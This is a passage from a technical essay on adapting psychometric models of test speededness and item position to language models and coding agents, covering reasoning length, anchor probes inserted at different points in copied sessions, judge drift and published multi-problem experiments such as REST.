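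Late onsets do little damage to a score, but they are hard to measure because few answers come after them. Goegebeur and colleagues simulated 2,000 students taking 40 questions. When the average onset was 91% of the way through, the estimates of how onsets vary became very imprecise, and the model without speededness did better on one of two standard criteria for choosing between models.

They then analyzed a mathematics placement test taken by 3,447 students at an American university. The test had 85 questions and a 90-minute limit. The gradual model fitted better than a Rasch model with guessing. On average, the decline began 63% of the way through the test, but it was usually slow. By their estimates, a student with the average onset and the median rate of decline would still be trying to solve 86% of questions at the end.

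But all of these students took the same form of the test, so some who seemed to run out of time may just not have learned the topics that came late in the test.

### What response times add

Response times can help with that ambiguity. Two students might each get two of the last ten questions right, but one spends a minute on each question and the other three seconds. The slow student probably found the questions hard, while the fast one can hardly have read them, so the fast student's answers are weak evidence of what that student knows.

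In a chapter of the book edited by Margolis and Feinberg, Steven Wise and Megan Kuhfeld call such answers rapid guesses. One common threshold is 10% of the average time for the question, up to ten seconds, so a question that takes a minute on average has a threshold of six seconds. The accuracy of rapid guesses is usually close to chance, which supports the label. But a student who knows a fact by heart or saw the questions in advance may also answer almost at once without guessing.

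*An Application of Item Response Time* (Wise and DeMars, 2006) builds response time into scoring with the effort-moderated model, which estimates ability from the answers that took a reasonable time and leaves out rapid guesses. Wise and Kuhfeld recommend leaving them out when a test is meant to measure what students know, as in PISA. For a licensing exam, they think it can be fair to count rapid guesses, because candidates are responsible for showing competence within the conditions of the exam.

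A threshold catches only the most extreme hurrying. To detect milder cases, statisticians can search each person's record for a change point by testing whether separate abilities before and after a given question fit better than a single ability for the whole test. In *Detecting Test Speededness Using Responses and/or Response Times*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept a split only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the extra ability. They apply the same method to working speed. In their simulations, answers and times together detected speededness best, followed by times alone, with answers alone far behind. Each right-or-wrong mark carries very little information, so it takes many of them to detect a change.

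A drop in both response time and accuracy on questions of known difficulty is suspicious. Speeding up alone is not always a bad sign. The statistics students in Naples, for example, answered later questions faster with no detectable loss of accuracy.

### Reasoning length in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the length of that text is a rough counterpart to response time. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted a standard psychometric model of accuracy and time to analyze it. Their model has one equation for accuracy and another for length:

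P(correct) = Φ(discrimination × ability + easiness)

log(reasoning length) = item's typical log length − sensitivity × speed + random variation

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve similar to the Rasch model's logistic curve. The statistical model gives each language model an ability and a speed, where low speed means long reasoning, and estimates the correlation between the two. If that correlation is strong, reasoning length helps estimate ability, even on a question that every language model gets wrong.

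Xu and colleagues gave more than 80 openly available models questions from four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 10,240 tokens for reasoning. Ability and speed had a strong negative correlation on all four sets, meaning that stronger models reasoned at greater length, and the correlation was strongest on the hardest problems. Including reasoning length also improved predictions on held-out questions, where the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual result was 0.18, compared with 0.27 for a statistical model of accuracy alone.

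The joint model can reward length for its own sake. On one set of 30 problems, a "Thinking" version of the model Qwen3-30B solved 15 with an average of 5,168 tokens, and an "Instruct" version solved 14 with an average of 5,922. The Thinking version ranked higher on accuracy alone, but the Instruct version ranked higher under the joint model. That is reasonable if length indicates ability, but it would seem strange to someone who only wanted the problems solved. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the pattern may differ among the strongest current models.

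The correlation compares different models, each answering every question in a fresh session, so it doesn't establish that a single model does worse work when it writes less at its fortieth task than at its first. To test this, an evaluator would have to add a position term to both equations and give the same items early and late in a session.

### Token limits, skipped tasks and shortcuts

The closest equivalent to a time limit for a language model is a cap on output, which may apply to one reply or a whole agent run and may count tokens, steps or minutes. When a run hits the cap, the tasks it never started are unreached items, and recording them as ordinary failures would make a limit on length look like a loss of ability. The task in progress at the cutoff is harder to score because the model attempted it but didn't finish. Its recorded reasoning length is only a minimum, since the model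 might have continued for much longer.

Models given many problems in one prompt sometimes skip some, which corresponds to omitting items on a test, and the evaluator has to decide how to interpret the omissions. Robitzsch's point about incentives largely applies here, because a score that ignores skipped tasks would favor a model that attempts only the easy ones. But a model may also lose track of a task it could have done. Giving it the skipped task alone in a fresh session would help show whether the task was too hard or the model lost track of it, a check that examiners can't easily run with students.

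Rushing might show up as shorter reasoning, fewer files read before an edit, or fewer tests run after it. Tokens and tool calls are better measures than minutes, which also depend on hardware and server load. Some agents take fewer steps late in a session, but this may be because they already know the code and need to read less of it, so the step count is hard to interpret without knowing whether the task succeeded.

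The gradual change model is fairly easy to apply to AI models. It needs no changes for multiple-choice questions. In a programming task, a blind guess has almost no chance of passing, so the formula reduces to P(can solve it) × P(still trying). "Trying" here only means working in the usual way, and a low P(still trying) doesn't show why the AI model stopped doing so.

Fatigue can't be the reason, because a language model does not tire. A student might recover after a night's rest, but a model given the same transcript the next morning would be in the same state as before.

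Token limits also work differently from time limits. Students see the clock and choose their own pace, whereas a developer or evaluator sets a model's token cap and often its level of reasoning effort, and training influences how much the model writes below that cap. Xu and colleagues treat reasoning length as the model's own choice, which is reasonable when comparing questions under one setting but not when comparing settings. A model that has no information about its remaining tokens would work normally until it was cut off, which calls for a statistical model of unreached items. If the software tells the model its remaining budget, a gradual decline becomes more plausible.

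Reasoning length is also harder to interpret than response time. A test taker who answers a hard question in three seconds is almost certainly guessing, but a model's short reasoning may be efficient, and its long reasoning may be unproductive. Xu and colleagues note that some models reason at length on hard problems and still get the answer wrong. If a model's answers late in a session are both longer and worse, it therefore doesn't seem to be rushing, and more tokens might not help.

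Evaluators of language models can test for speededness by saving the transcript just before a late item and running that item many times from there, with the usual limit and with a much higher one. If success returns to its fresh-session level under the higher limit, the usual limit was the problem. If it stays low, something else in the session is probably responsible. The closest equivalent for people is to assign time limits at random, as the National Board of Medical Examiners did with an American licensing exam for doctors. Scores were higher with more time, especially among the weaker candidates, but examiners could not retest the same candidate from the same point in the exam.

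## Fitting a position model to agent transcripts

An evaluator can copy a session with a language model at any point and continue each copy with a different item. The same model can therefore attempt the same task after 0, 20 and 40 turns of other work, as many times as the budget allows. Human tests allow only a rougher version of this comparison, because a student who repeats a question has already seen it.

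The evaluator inserts a set of fixed items, called anchor probes, at chosen positions in otherwise varied sessions. They also run the same probes with no session history as a control. A statistical model then separates the effect of position from the difficulty of the probes.

### Choosing the probes

Accuracy probes work best as small, self-contained tasks with an automatic check, such as fixing a bug in a short file the agent has not touched. If a probe involves files the agent has already edited, the result also depends on the state of those files. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive bug fixes. Success per bug was 58.9% when the code started in a correct state and 36.5% when it carried over the results of earlier fixes.

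Very easy probes give little information about a shift in logits. An answer to a probe that the model gets right 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much as an answer to one it gets right half the time. But the success rate also needs room to fall, so 60 to 90% in fresh sessions is a sensible target.

Instruction probes check whether an agent follows a standing rule. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every function it wrote or changed with a particular comment. A program can check for the comment without any judgment. The comment also doesn't appear by accident, since none of the 1,669 functions the agent produced in sessions without the rule had it.

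In the fresh-session control, the rule comes just before the item. A failure late in a session can mean that the model has lost track of the rule, or that it follows rules less well when the context is long. Restating the rule before some of the late probes helps distinguish these explanations, since a reminder should help only if the model has lost track of the rule.

A safety probe might be an email that asks the agent to send a customer database to an outside address, with simulated tools so that nothing leaks. The agent should refuse whether the email arrives at turn 1 or turn 50. Each probe needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request to send the public price list to the same address. If the agent refuses both more often late in a session, it has become more cautious in general, not better at recognizing danger.

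Each probe also needs several wordings. Jo and Wilson (2025) show in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* that separating a model's performance from the effect of phrasing requires a varied sample of phrasings, just as separating difficulty from position requires varying the question order. They tested fairly small open models on original benchmark wordings and sets of rewordings. In 38 of 56 combinations of model and task, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points.

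### Placing the probes in sessions

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's persona during long coding sessions, uses a procedure that works for any kind of probe. The software saves the session at a given step, asks the probe only in a copy, and then discards the copy, so the original session continues unaffected.

With copies, every probe can appear at every position in every session, so the evaluator doesn't need to rotate the probes but still needs to rotate the ordinary tasks between them. If all sessions run the same 20 tasks in the same order, the twentieth task always comes just before the late probes, and any effect peculiar to that task looks like an effect of position.

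Some products don't allow copying. The probes then have to go into the live session in rotated order, like PISA's clusters of questions.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tests the same rules at six depths between turn 5 and turn 25, mostly with 30 trials for each combination of model, condition and depth. That is enough to detect a large drop in compliance but not a gradual decline. If a model passes 24 of 30 trials (80%), its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%.

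The log for each probe should include the number of turns so far, the number of tokens in the context window and any compactions. Turns and tokens both need to be logged because the number of tokens per turn can change during a session. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) followed six agent configurations through uninterrupted runs of up to six hours, and average response length fell by 30 to 45% between the first two hours and hours 3 to 5. In runs like these, later turns add less of the model's own text than earlier ones, so a decline that is steady per token would seem to slow down when measured per turn. The evaluator has to vary turns and tokens independently to separate their effects, for instance by having the tools return long output in some sessions and short output in others.

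The software around the model belongs in the log too. Truong and Koyejo point out that the test taker in an agent benchmark is the model together with its scaffold (the program that runs the loop and supplies the tools). In McMillan's study, Claude Opus 4.7 needed a newer version of Claude Code than the other models, and that version turned on a different thinking mode by default. McMillan therefore couldn't separate the effects of the model, the Claude Code version and the thinking mode.

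### Checking that a copy matches the original

Copying an agent session means copying files, databases and running programs as well as the conversation text. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily such a copy can go wrong, using a benchmark in which tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the copying. At each of 24 points, they saved the state and restored it five times.

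The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

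Researchers therefore need to compare at least some copies with the uncopied session, not only with each other. The final grades were the same in every condition, so checking only outcomes would also have missed the fault. The experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such a fault would change a model's behavior.

In a position study, copies of a session must have the same chance of success as the original. They don't have to reproduce it word for word, which may be impossible with a model on a company's servers. To compare the chances of success, the evaluator can continue some sessions both as copies and as originals, with the history unedited, and check that the success rates agree within a margin fixed in advance.

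### The statistical model

The basic equation for one kind of probe is:

logit P(success) = ability of this AI model − difficulty of this item + session effect + slope of this AI model × position

Position is the number of turns before the probe. It is zero in a fresh session, so "ability" means performance with no history. The slope means the same as in human tests. The session effect covers whatever is peculiar to one history, such as an unusually confusing set of files, so it is zero for fresh runs.

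Human tests have thousands of test takers who each answer a few dozen questions, whereas a study of agents might have three AI models and 10,000 runs. The items and sessions are samples from much larger sets that the evaluator cares about, so their effects should be random effects, like students' persistence in the PISA models. Each AI model instead gets a separate ability and slope, because three models are too few to estimate how models in general vary.

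*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) treats both models and questions as random effects, with 4 models and 1,509 questions. Questions account for an estimated 34% of the variance on the logit scale and models for 4%. The 95% interval for the models runs from 0 to 54%, so the data are compatible with the choice of model making no difference or a very large one.

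Leaving out the item effects would be a mistake, because items differ so much in difficulty. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how models give in to pressure from users, the standard deviation between items is 1.66 logits, so if an average item has a 50% success rate, an item one standard deviation easier has an 84% success rate.

In practice, slopes also vary. A session that goes badly early on may decline faster than others, and some probes will be more sensitive to position than others. The equation can include both:

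slope = slope of this AI model + deviation of this item + deviation of this session

Without the session deviations, the analysis would treat 500 probes from each of 20 sessions as 10,000 nearly independent observations, even though probes from the same session share a history. The estimated slope might be about right, but the margin of error would be far too small. A simple check is to resample whole sessions at random and see how much the slope changes.

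With enough positions, a curve can replace the straight line, as in the model Trendtel and Robitzsch fitted to PISA data. A decline might also start at a different point in each session. *A Position-Sensitive Mixture Item Response Model* (Kanopka and Domingue, 2025) combines two response curves for each item instead of giving it a single difficulty that shifts steadily. Compaction can change behavior abruptly, so the model needs a separate term that is 0 before the first compaction and 1 after it.

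### Two AI models with nearly the same average

The following numbers are invented. Models A and B each attempt 20 accuracy probes in fresh sessions, after 20 turns, and after 40 turns. Each model answers every probe 25 times at each position, giving 500 answers per position.

| | Fresh | After 20 turns | After 40 turns | Average | Change, fresh to 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 84% | 76% | 82.7% | −0.84 logits |
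| Model B | 84% | 83% | 82% | 83.0% | −0.14 logits |

The two models' averages differ by a third of a percentage point. A leaderboard based on fresh sessions would put A ahead by four points, but after 40 turns A is six points behind. If both trends stayed linear on the logit scale, A would be at about 68% after 60 turns and B at about 81%.

The two changes differ by 0.70 logits. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about 0.2 to 1.2, so A almost certainly declines faster than B. With 100 answers per position instead of 500, the interval would run from −0.4 to 1.8, which is too wide to tell which declines faster. The real intervals would be wider, because the answers share probes and histories. Even 500 answers per position are too few to establish the shape of the decline. A loses 0.33 logits over the first 20 turns and 0.51 over the next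 20, but chance could easily produce that difference even if the true decline were linear.

The −0.84 describes A's average success rate, and the effect on a single probe is larger. Some probes are so easy or so hard for A that a shift in logits hardly changes the result, which makes the change in the average smaller. If the probes varied in difficulty as much as the items in *Talked Out of the Truth*, the model with item effects would estimate a change of about −1.2 logits from the same data. Both numbers are correct, but a study has to state which one it reports. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which models how well language models follow instructions under increasing load, estimates the effect on single requests and then averages over their difficulty to get an overall success rate.

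Suppose that model C works through a project in a fixed order, and the evaluator scores the project's own tasks instead of using probes. C completes 88% of the early tasks and 68% of the late ones, a drop of 1.24 logits that looks worse than A's. But when C gets the late tasks in fresh sessions, it still completes only 73% of them. About 1.0 of the 1.24 logits therefore comes from the late tasks being harder, and the effect of position is −0.24. If the late tasks had been easier than the early ones, the evaluator could have missed the same position effect.

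### Three outcomes in one analysis

An evaluator could fit the equation separately to accuracy, instruction following and safety. A joint model can also show whether they change together. Each outcome has its own probes, abilities and slopes, and each session has its own deviation for each outcome:

logit P(success on this outcome) = ability on this outcome − difficulty of this item + (slope on this outcome + this session's deviation on this outcome) × position

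The analysis estimates the correlations among a session's three deviations. This version leaves out the separate session effect, because including it as well would give six terms per session and 15 correlations, too many to estimate from a few dozen sessions. Xu and colleagues used a similar structure for accuracy and reasoning length, but they estimated the correlation across more than 80 language models. With only a few models, the correlations have to be estimated across sessions instead.

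If accuracy and instruction following drop in the same sessions, the cause is probably something that affects the model's work generally, such as a confusing history, and starting a fresh session might help with both. If instruction following drops in sessions where accuracy doesn't drop, the model may just be losing track of the rule, and repeating it could be enough. The correlations can't prove either explanation, but they suggest which remedy to test first.

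Estimating these correlations precisely takes many sessions. Even if the evaluator knew every session's deviations exactly, an observed correlation of 0.5 across 25 sessions would have a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.75. With 100 sessions, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63. More probes per session make the estimates of the deviations more precise but can't make up for having too few sessions.

Safety is harder still to measure because a good model may refuse nearly every dangerous request. If it never fails in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. If there are no failures at one position, the standard estimate of the slope can become infinite. Bayesian methods avoid this by assuming in advance that extreme slopes are unlikely, but the answer then depends partly on that assumption. It is better to include some probes that the model sometimes fails in fresh sessions.

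The slopes also don't show which decline matters more. A loss of half a logit on coding tasks may be a nuisance, while the same loss on requests to leak private data could be a reason not to deploy the model.

### Carry-over from earlier work

Agents' mistakes tend to cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) looks at tool calls that depart from the usual path to a solution. After one such call, the next was more likely to be off the path too, by about 25 percentage points in failed runs and 21 in successful ones. The comparison is within runs, so differences in overall quality between runs don't explain the increase.

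If one probe influences another, it violates the basic model's assumption of local independence. Running each probe in a separate copy of the session prevents this, since each copy ends after its probe. But the copies still inherit everything the agent did in the original session. If a probe fails after 40 turns, the cause could be the length of the history or the mistakes in it.

It may be tempting to add the number of earlier mistakes to the equation. But if long sessions do harm partly *by* producing mistakes, this adjustment would remove some of the very effect that the evaluator wants to measure. It is better to run the same probe after different histories:

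- the real history
- filler with the same number of turns and tokens
- the real history with its mistakes repaired

If filler lowers performance as much as the real history does, length is probably responsible. If only the real history lowers it, the content matters. *ContextEcho* includes a comparison with this kind of filler, at about 30,000 characters, but notes that it doesn't show which aspect of the real content makes the difference.

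Repairing a history is hard because the files have to match it. If the transcript shows a correct edit but the file still contains the bug, the agent is in a situation that could never arise naturally. This mismatch is likely to hurt the agent, as the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) indicates. Copies also need enough steps to finish. In the same study, about 79% of continuations ran into a limit of 24 steps. If late probes take more steps than early ones, a tight limit can create a decline by itself.

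### Which sessions last long enough

In ordinary use, sessions that reach turn 40 differ from typical sessions. Suppose half of all sessions involve easy work, with 90% success throughout, and end by turn 20. The other half involve hard work, with 70% success throughout, and continue to turn 40. Average success falls from 80% at turn 10 to 70% at turn 40, a drop of more than half a logit, although no session got worse. The bias can also go the other way if agents that are doing badly crash or give up early, leaving only the good runs.

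The best solution is to fix session length in advance and probe every session at every position. If some sessions still end early, the evaluator should report how many, and compare late probes with early ones from the same sessions. With logs from real users, this comparison within sessions is often the only option. It removes stable differences between sessions, but users who continue because the agent has started to do well can still distort the result.

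### Probes that change the session

A probe in a live session becomes part of the history. A safety probe can make the model more guarded, and a coding probe can give it practice. A rule the agent has just had to apply is also more recent in the input.

Copying avoids all of this, but in a live session, the evaluator should use few probes and give no feedback on them. Truong and colleagues similarly recommend items without feedback to measure ability at moments when the test taker isn't learning from the test. Some sessions should have only one probe, placed late. If the model does equally well on that probe in sessions with and without earlier probes, the earlier ones probably did little harm.

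### Judges that change with length

Many studies use a second language model as the judge, and the judge may also get worse with longer input. Suppose a model answers correctly 88% of the time at every position. Suppose also that the judge never accepts a wrong answer, but accepts 98% of correct answers in short transcripts and only 90% in long ones. The measured success rate then falls from 86% to 79%, which creates a false position effect of half a logit.

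Automatic checks avoid the problem. Where a judge is necessary, it should see the probe, the answer and as little of the rest of the transcript as possible. If it has to see the whole transcript, the evaluator can insert identical answers into short and long transcripts and compare the marks. People should also grade a sample of answers from early and late in the session.

A more formal check could build on Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They applied an item response model for graded scores to seven AI judges:

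logit P(score of at least k) = discrimination × (quality of the answer − threshold for k)

Choi and colleagues gave each judge slightly different versions of the same instructions, with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms. Each version had its own discrimination and thresholds, but the quality of an answer stayed the same across versions. An evaluator could replace the altered instructions with transcripts of different lengths. Higher thresholds in long transcripts would mean the judge had become stricter, and lower discrimination would mean its scores depended less on quality.

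### The closest published analyses

As of December 2026, a search of arXiv and a smaller search of the wider web found no study that fits a full item position model to agent transcripts. In a full model, the same items appear at different positions, and the analysis estimates both each item's difficulty and a position slope. Such a study could exist in a journal the searches didn't cover or inside a company.

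Many studies include part of this approach. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) and *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) fit item response models to coding agents, but they use one result per task and don't include position within a session. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) follows the same idea as Fischer's linear logistic test model, but it explains difficulty by an item's demands rather than its position. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) has a position term for each language model, but that term refers to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

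Other studies include time but not item difficulty in the psychometric sense. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) estimates how the effect of personalization changes from turn to turn, with random effects for conversation topic. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) model the hazard, which is the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail at a given step. Hazard models suit events that end a run, but a position model is better when the agent can fail at turn 10, succeed at turn 11 and fail again at turn 30.

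McMillan's study comes closest to fitting a position model to agent transcripts. Its main analysis covers 11,637 functions from 1,150 Claude Code sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and uses each function's position in the order of writing to predict whether it has the required comment. With random effects for session and coding task, the slope is −0.058 logits per function, which would lower compliance from 70% on the first function to 51% on the fifteenth. The slope was also negative with Claude Opus 4.6 and on a second codebase.

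The slope varied widely between tasks. It was −0.185 for building an analytics dashboard, −0.046 for reworking a sidebar and about zero for adding a login system. McMillan let the overall level of compliance vary across sessions and tasks but fitted a single slope for all of them. The margin of error on the average slope (−0.066 to −0.050) is therefore too narrow to predict the slope for a new task.

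After declining, compliance recovered somewhat near the end of sessions, mostly because the mix of files had changed. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the middle and 14% late in the session. Compliance stayed high throughout in page and layout files, which made up more of the late functions.

McMillan noticed the decline while exploring the data and calls for an independent replication. The agent chose the order of the functions, so the early and late ones were different items. Without copied sessions or a fresh-session control, nobody knows how often the agent would have added the comment to its fifteenth function if it had written that one first.

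## Experiments that give a model the same question at different positions

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming questions, using a rotated order like that of the PISA booklets. Each prompt contained several consecutive questions from a benchmark and told the model to answer them one by one. With three questions per prompt, the first prompt contains questions 1, 2 and 3, the second contains 2, 3 and 4, and so on, wrapping around at the end, so every question appears once in each position. The model sees all the questions from the start and answers them in a single reply, so position here means place in the prompt.

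DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model of early 2025, solved 81.7% of the problems in AIME24, a set of 30 from an American mathematics competition, when it got them one at a time. With two to five per prompt it averaged 52.5%. These are the AIME24 scores of four of the models:

| Problems per prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 31.3% |
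| o4-mini | 73.3% | 62.5% | 53.9% | 52.5% | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 76.7% | 65.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.2% | 35.0% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 5.8% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.2% with one problem per prompt and 95.8% with twelve. The drop is small even in logits, a scale that stretches differences near 100%. It is about 0.1 logits, compared with 2.3 logits on AIME24 with five problems per prompt.

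This fits an earlier result noted by Pan and colleagues. Wang, Kodner and Rambow found in 2024 that a question's position made a negligible difference, but they mostly tested simple text classification. Models can also do badly on easier questions, however. Nemotron-Nano-8B fell from 91.4% to 18.7% on GSM8K with twelve problems per prompt, yet scored 82.2% on the harder MATH500 with nine.

Models that score the same on single questions can also differ widely when a prompt contains several. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters both scored 83.4% on MATH500 when given one problem at a time. With nine problems per prompt, one scored 67.1% and the other 22.4%. The higher-scoring model had received extra training that rewards short reasoning.

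### Position against load

The falls in the table combine the effect of position with the effect of load, meaning how many problems share the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 scored 31.3% with five problems per prompt. It could have solved about 31% at every position, which would be an effect of load alone, or it could still have solved 81.7% of the problems that came first and about 19% of the rest.

An evaluator can separate the effect of load from the effect of position with two comparisons. Comparing a problem placed first in a set with the same problem given alone measures the effect of load, because the model hasn't answered anything else yet. Comparing later places with first place then measures the effect of position. Pan and colleagues plotted accuracy by position and found that models did better on earlier questions, and that accuracy on later ones tended to fall as the number of questions grew.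 So there is a position effect as well as a load effect, but they didn't fit a slope to the position effect.

For DeepSeek-R1 on AIME24, any such slope would be imprecise. Its scores with several problems per prompt all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, 90, 120 and 150, which suggests that each prompt ran only once. With five problems per prompt, that leaves 30 answers per position, so a score of 31% at one position could plausibly reflect a true rate from 18% to 49%. As in PISA, the rotation also keeps the same items next to each other, so carry-over from one item to the next could look like an effect of position.

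Pan and colleagues also sorted the questions within each prompt by difficulty. Overall accuracy was consistently higher when the questions went from easy to hard than from hard to easy. They argue that this happens because a hard first problem sets off long, redundant reasoning that interferes with later problems.

That may be right, but a plain position effect could produce the same result. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on an easy problem and a 10% chance on a hard one, and coming second costs 1 logit. It averages 47% with the easy problem first and 43% with the hard one first, because a late position costs little on a problem that the model would probably fail anyway. (If its chance on the hard problem were 50%, putting the hard one first would be better.)

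### Skipped questions and other causes

Models sometimes skipped questions, which Pan and colleagues call question omission. In their example, a model reasons about the first problem, answers it and stops. Omissions and reasoning errors were the two main types of error for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME24. The model could solve most of these problems when given one at a time, so difficulty is probably not why it skipped them.

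As with questions that students skip, scoring a model's omissions as wrong makes the decline look steeper if omissions are more common at later positions. Reporting the share of problems attempted and the accuracy on attempted problems separately at each position would show whether this is happening.

The limit on output seems to matter less. Pan and colleagues allowed reasoning models 32,000 tokens per reply. When they raised the limit to 128,000 for two models, AIME24 scores changed by less than half a percentage point. Some smaller models often hit the limit, but many of their replies repeated the same phrase endlessly, which a higher limit wouldn't fix.

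Part of the measured drop in accuracy came from the scoring program, which looked for each answer in a fixed format. When Pan and colleagues had a language model extract the answers instead, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average accuracy on MATH500 with several problems per prompt rose from 66.8% to 70.6%. Most of the drop remained, since the model scored 93% on single problems.

### A shared token budget

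Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication on 2026 models in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*. They gave seven models, including preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. The prompt stated a single token budget for the whole exam. A separate set of exams used programming questions.

The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones. In exams with randomly ordered problems, the correlation between a problem's position and the tokens used on it, after adjusting for difficulty, was −0.17 with 5 problems, −0.38 with 10 and −0.48 with 20. In the 20-problem exams, DeepSeek-V4 Pro used no reasoning tokens on 61% of the problems, and Flash used none on 69%. Telling the models to plan their budget made most of them reach more problems, but they still largely followed the order of the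 prompt.

These correlations describe effort, not accuracy. Fan and colleagues also gave each problem alone, with an equal share of the budget. Compared with this baseline, models scored 2.6 points higher on average on the shared exam with 5 problems, about the same with 10, and 5.0 points lower with 20. The drop with 20 problems is on top of any loss from having fewer tokens per problem, and it includes the effects of both the models' poor division of the budget and any interference between problems.

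When easier problems were worth more points, the DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower with the hard problems first than with the easy ones first. This scoring rule exaggerates the difference, because the problems the models didn't reach were worth more points.

Trouble finding the later problems in the prompt probably doesn't explain the neglect. In Li and colleagues' multi-document experiments, the position of the relevant document affected accuracy less in two reasoning models, one of them DeepSeek-V4-Pro, than in models without reasoning. A model can apparently read the whole input well and still spend most of its effort on the start of a list.

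### Five facts in one answer

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 topics from Wikipedia. For each topic, the models got one long question covering five facts, such as when the First Punic War occurred and what Hannibal crossed Italy with, and also a separate question for each fact.

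In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth, a drop of 0.89 logits over four steps, or about 0.22 per position.

But this slope may partly reflect differences between the facts. The paper doesn't mention rotating the facts, so they apparently stayed in the order in which another model, o3-mini, wrote them after reading the encyclopedia article. o3-mini may well have started with questions about basic facts and moved on to details.

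The scores support this suspicion. Most of the models got only 30 to 50% of the separate questions right, so they were right more often on the first fact in a long answer than on the typical fact asked alone. The first facts were probably easier than average, unless asking for five facts at once helps with the first. Accuracy on the separate questions, broken down by the same five positions, would show whether they were easier, but the paper gives only overall averages for those questions.

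The comparison between long and separate questions is more reliable because both use the same 3,000 facts. All but the two smallest models did better on the separate questions, so requesting the facts together hurts performance, even if the slope of −0.22 is too steep.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also describe "momentum," in which right answers make further right answers more likely and errors lead to more errors. However, runs like this also appear when some topics are simply easier than others. Suppose that a model has a 58% chance on every fact in half the topics and a 20% chance in the other half, and that no answer influences any other. The chance that the next answer is right would be:

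| | Reported | Without any influence |
|---|---|---|
| Just after a wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| After four right answers in a row | 57% | 57% |
| Just after a right answer | 45% | 48% |
| After three wrong answers in a row | 24% | 25% |

The two percentages are invented to fit, but such a split is realistic because half of the topics came from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and half from the least viewed, and the models also differed in strength. A run of right answers suggests a well-known topic or a strong model, either of which is enough reason to expect another right answer.

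This doesn't rule out momentum. A better test would be to write the first answer for the model, correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others, and compare its accuracy on the same later facts. (Experiments on errors that cause later errors do something similar.)

### Word position within a long answer

The most detailed model of position within a reply comes from *Instruction Capacity*, an October 2026 study of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. GPT-4o mini had to copy a meaningless stream of nouns while applying a list of replacement rules, such as turning every "lake" into "stone." Each word that needs replacing is an item, which a program can check. The software shuffled the words, so harder words didn't systematically come later. The 2,958 requests produced 642,430 items.

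Position makes little difference until around word 80 of the answer for short texts and word 600 for the longest ones. After that, each doubling of the word position lowers the log-odds of a correct replacement by 2.67. If the chance were 95% at word 1,000, it would be 57% at word 2,000 and 8% at word 4,000.

The slope is so steep partly because the starting level is so high. Under the easiest conditions, the fitted starting level is 18.8 logits, or about one error in 150 million replacements. This is an extrapolation, since 642,430 trials are too few to observe such a rate. When replacements are rare, the model can lose many logits before errors become noticeable, and the estimated success rate stays at 95% or more for about 3,300 words.

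The study also separates the effect of position from the effects of several kinds of load. Doubling the number of rules lowers performance by 0.43 logits, and replacing every word lowers it by about 9 logits compared with replacing very few. A longer source text lowers performance from the start of the answer, by 1.6 logits per doubling beyond roughly 270 words. Far into the answer, however, position limits performance and the length of the source text hardly matters. A statistical model that only added a term for length and a term for position could not represent this interaction.

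In a third of its answers, GPT-4o mini skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early, and the scoring counts every replacement after that point as wrong. The slope of −2.67 therefore apparently combines a gradual loss of accuracy with sudden breakdowns, which psychometricians would treat more like unreached items. The statistical model gives each request its own level but not its own slope, so the reported margin of error (±0.31) is probably too small. The paper cautions that there is no reason to assume other language models follow the same curves.

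### From one reply to a session of several hours

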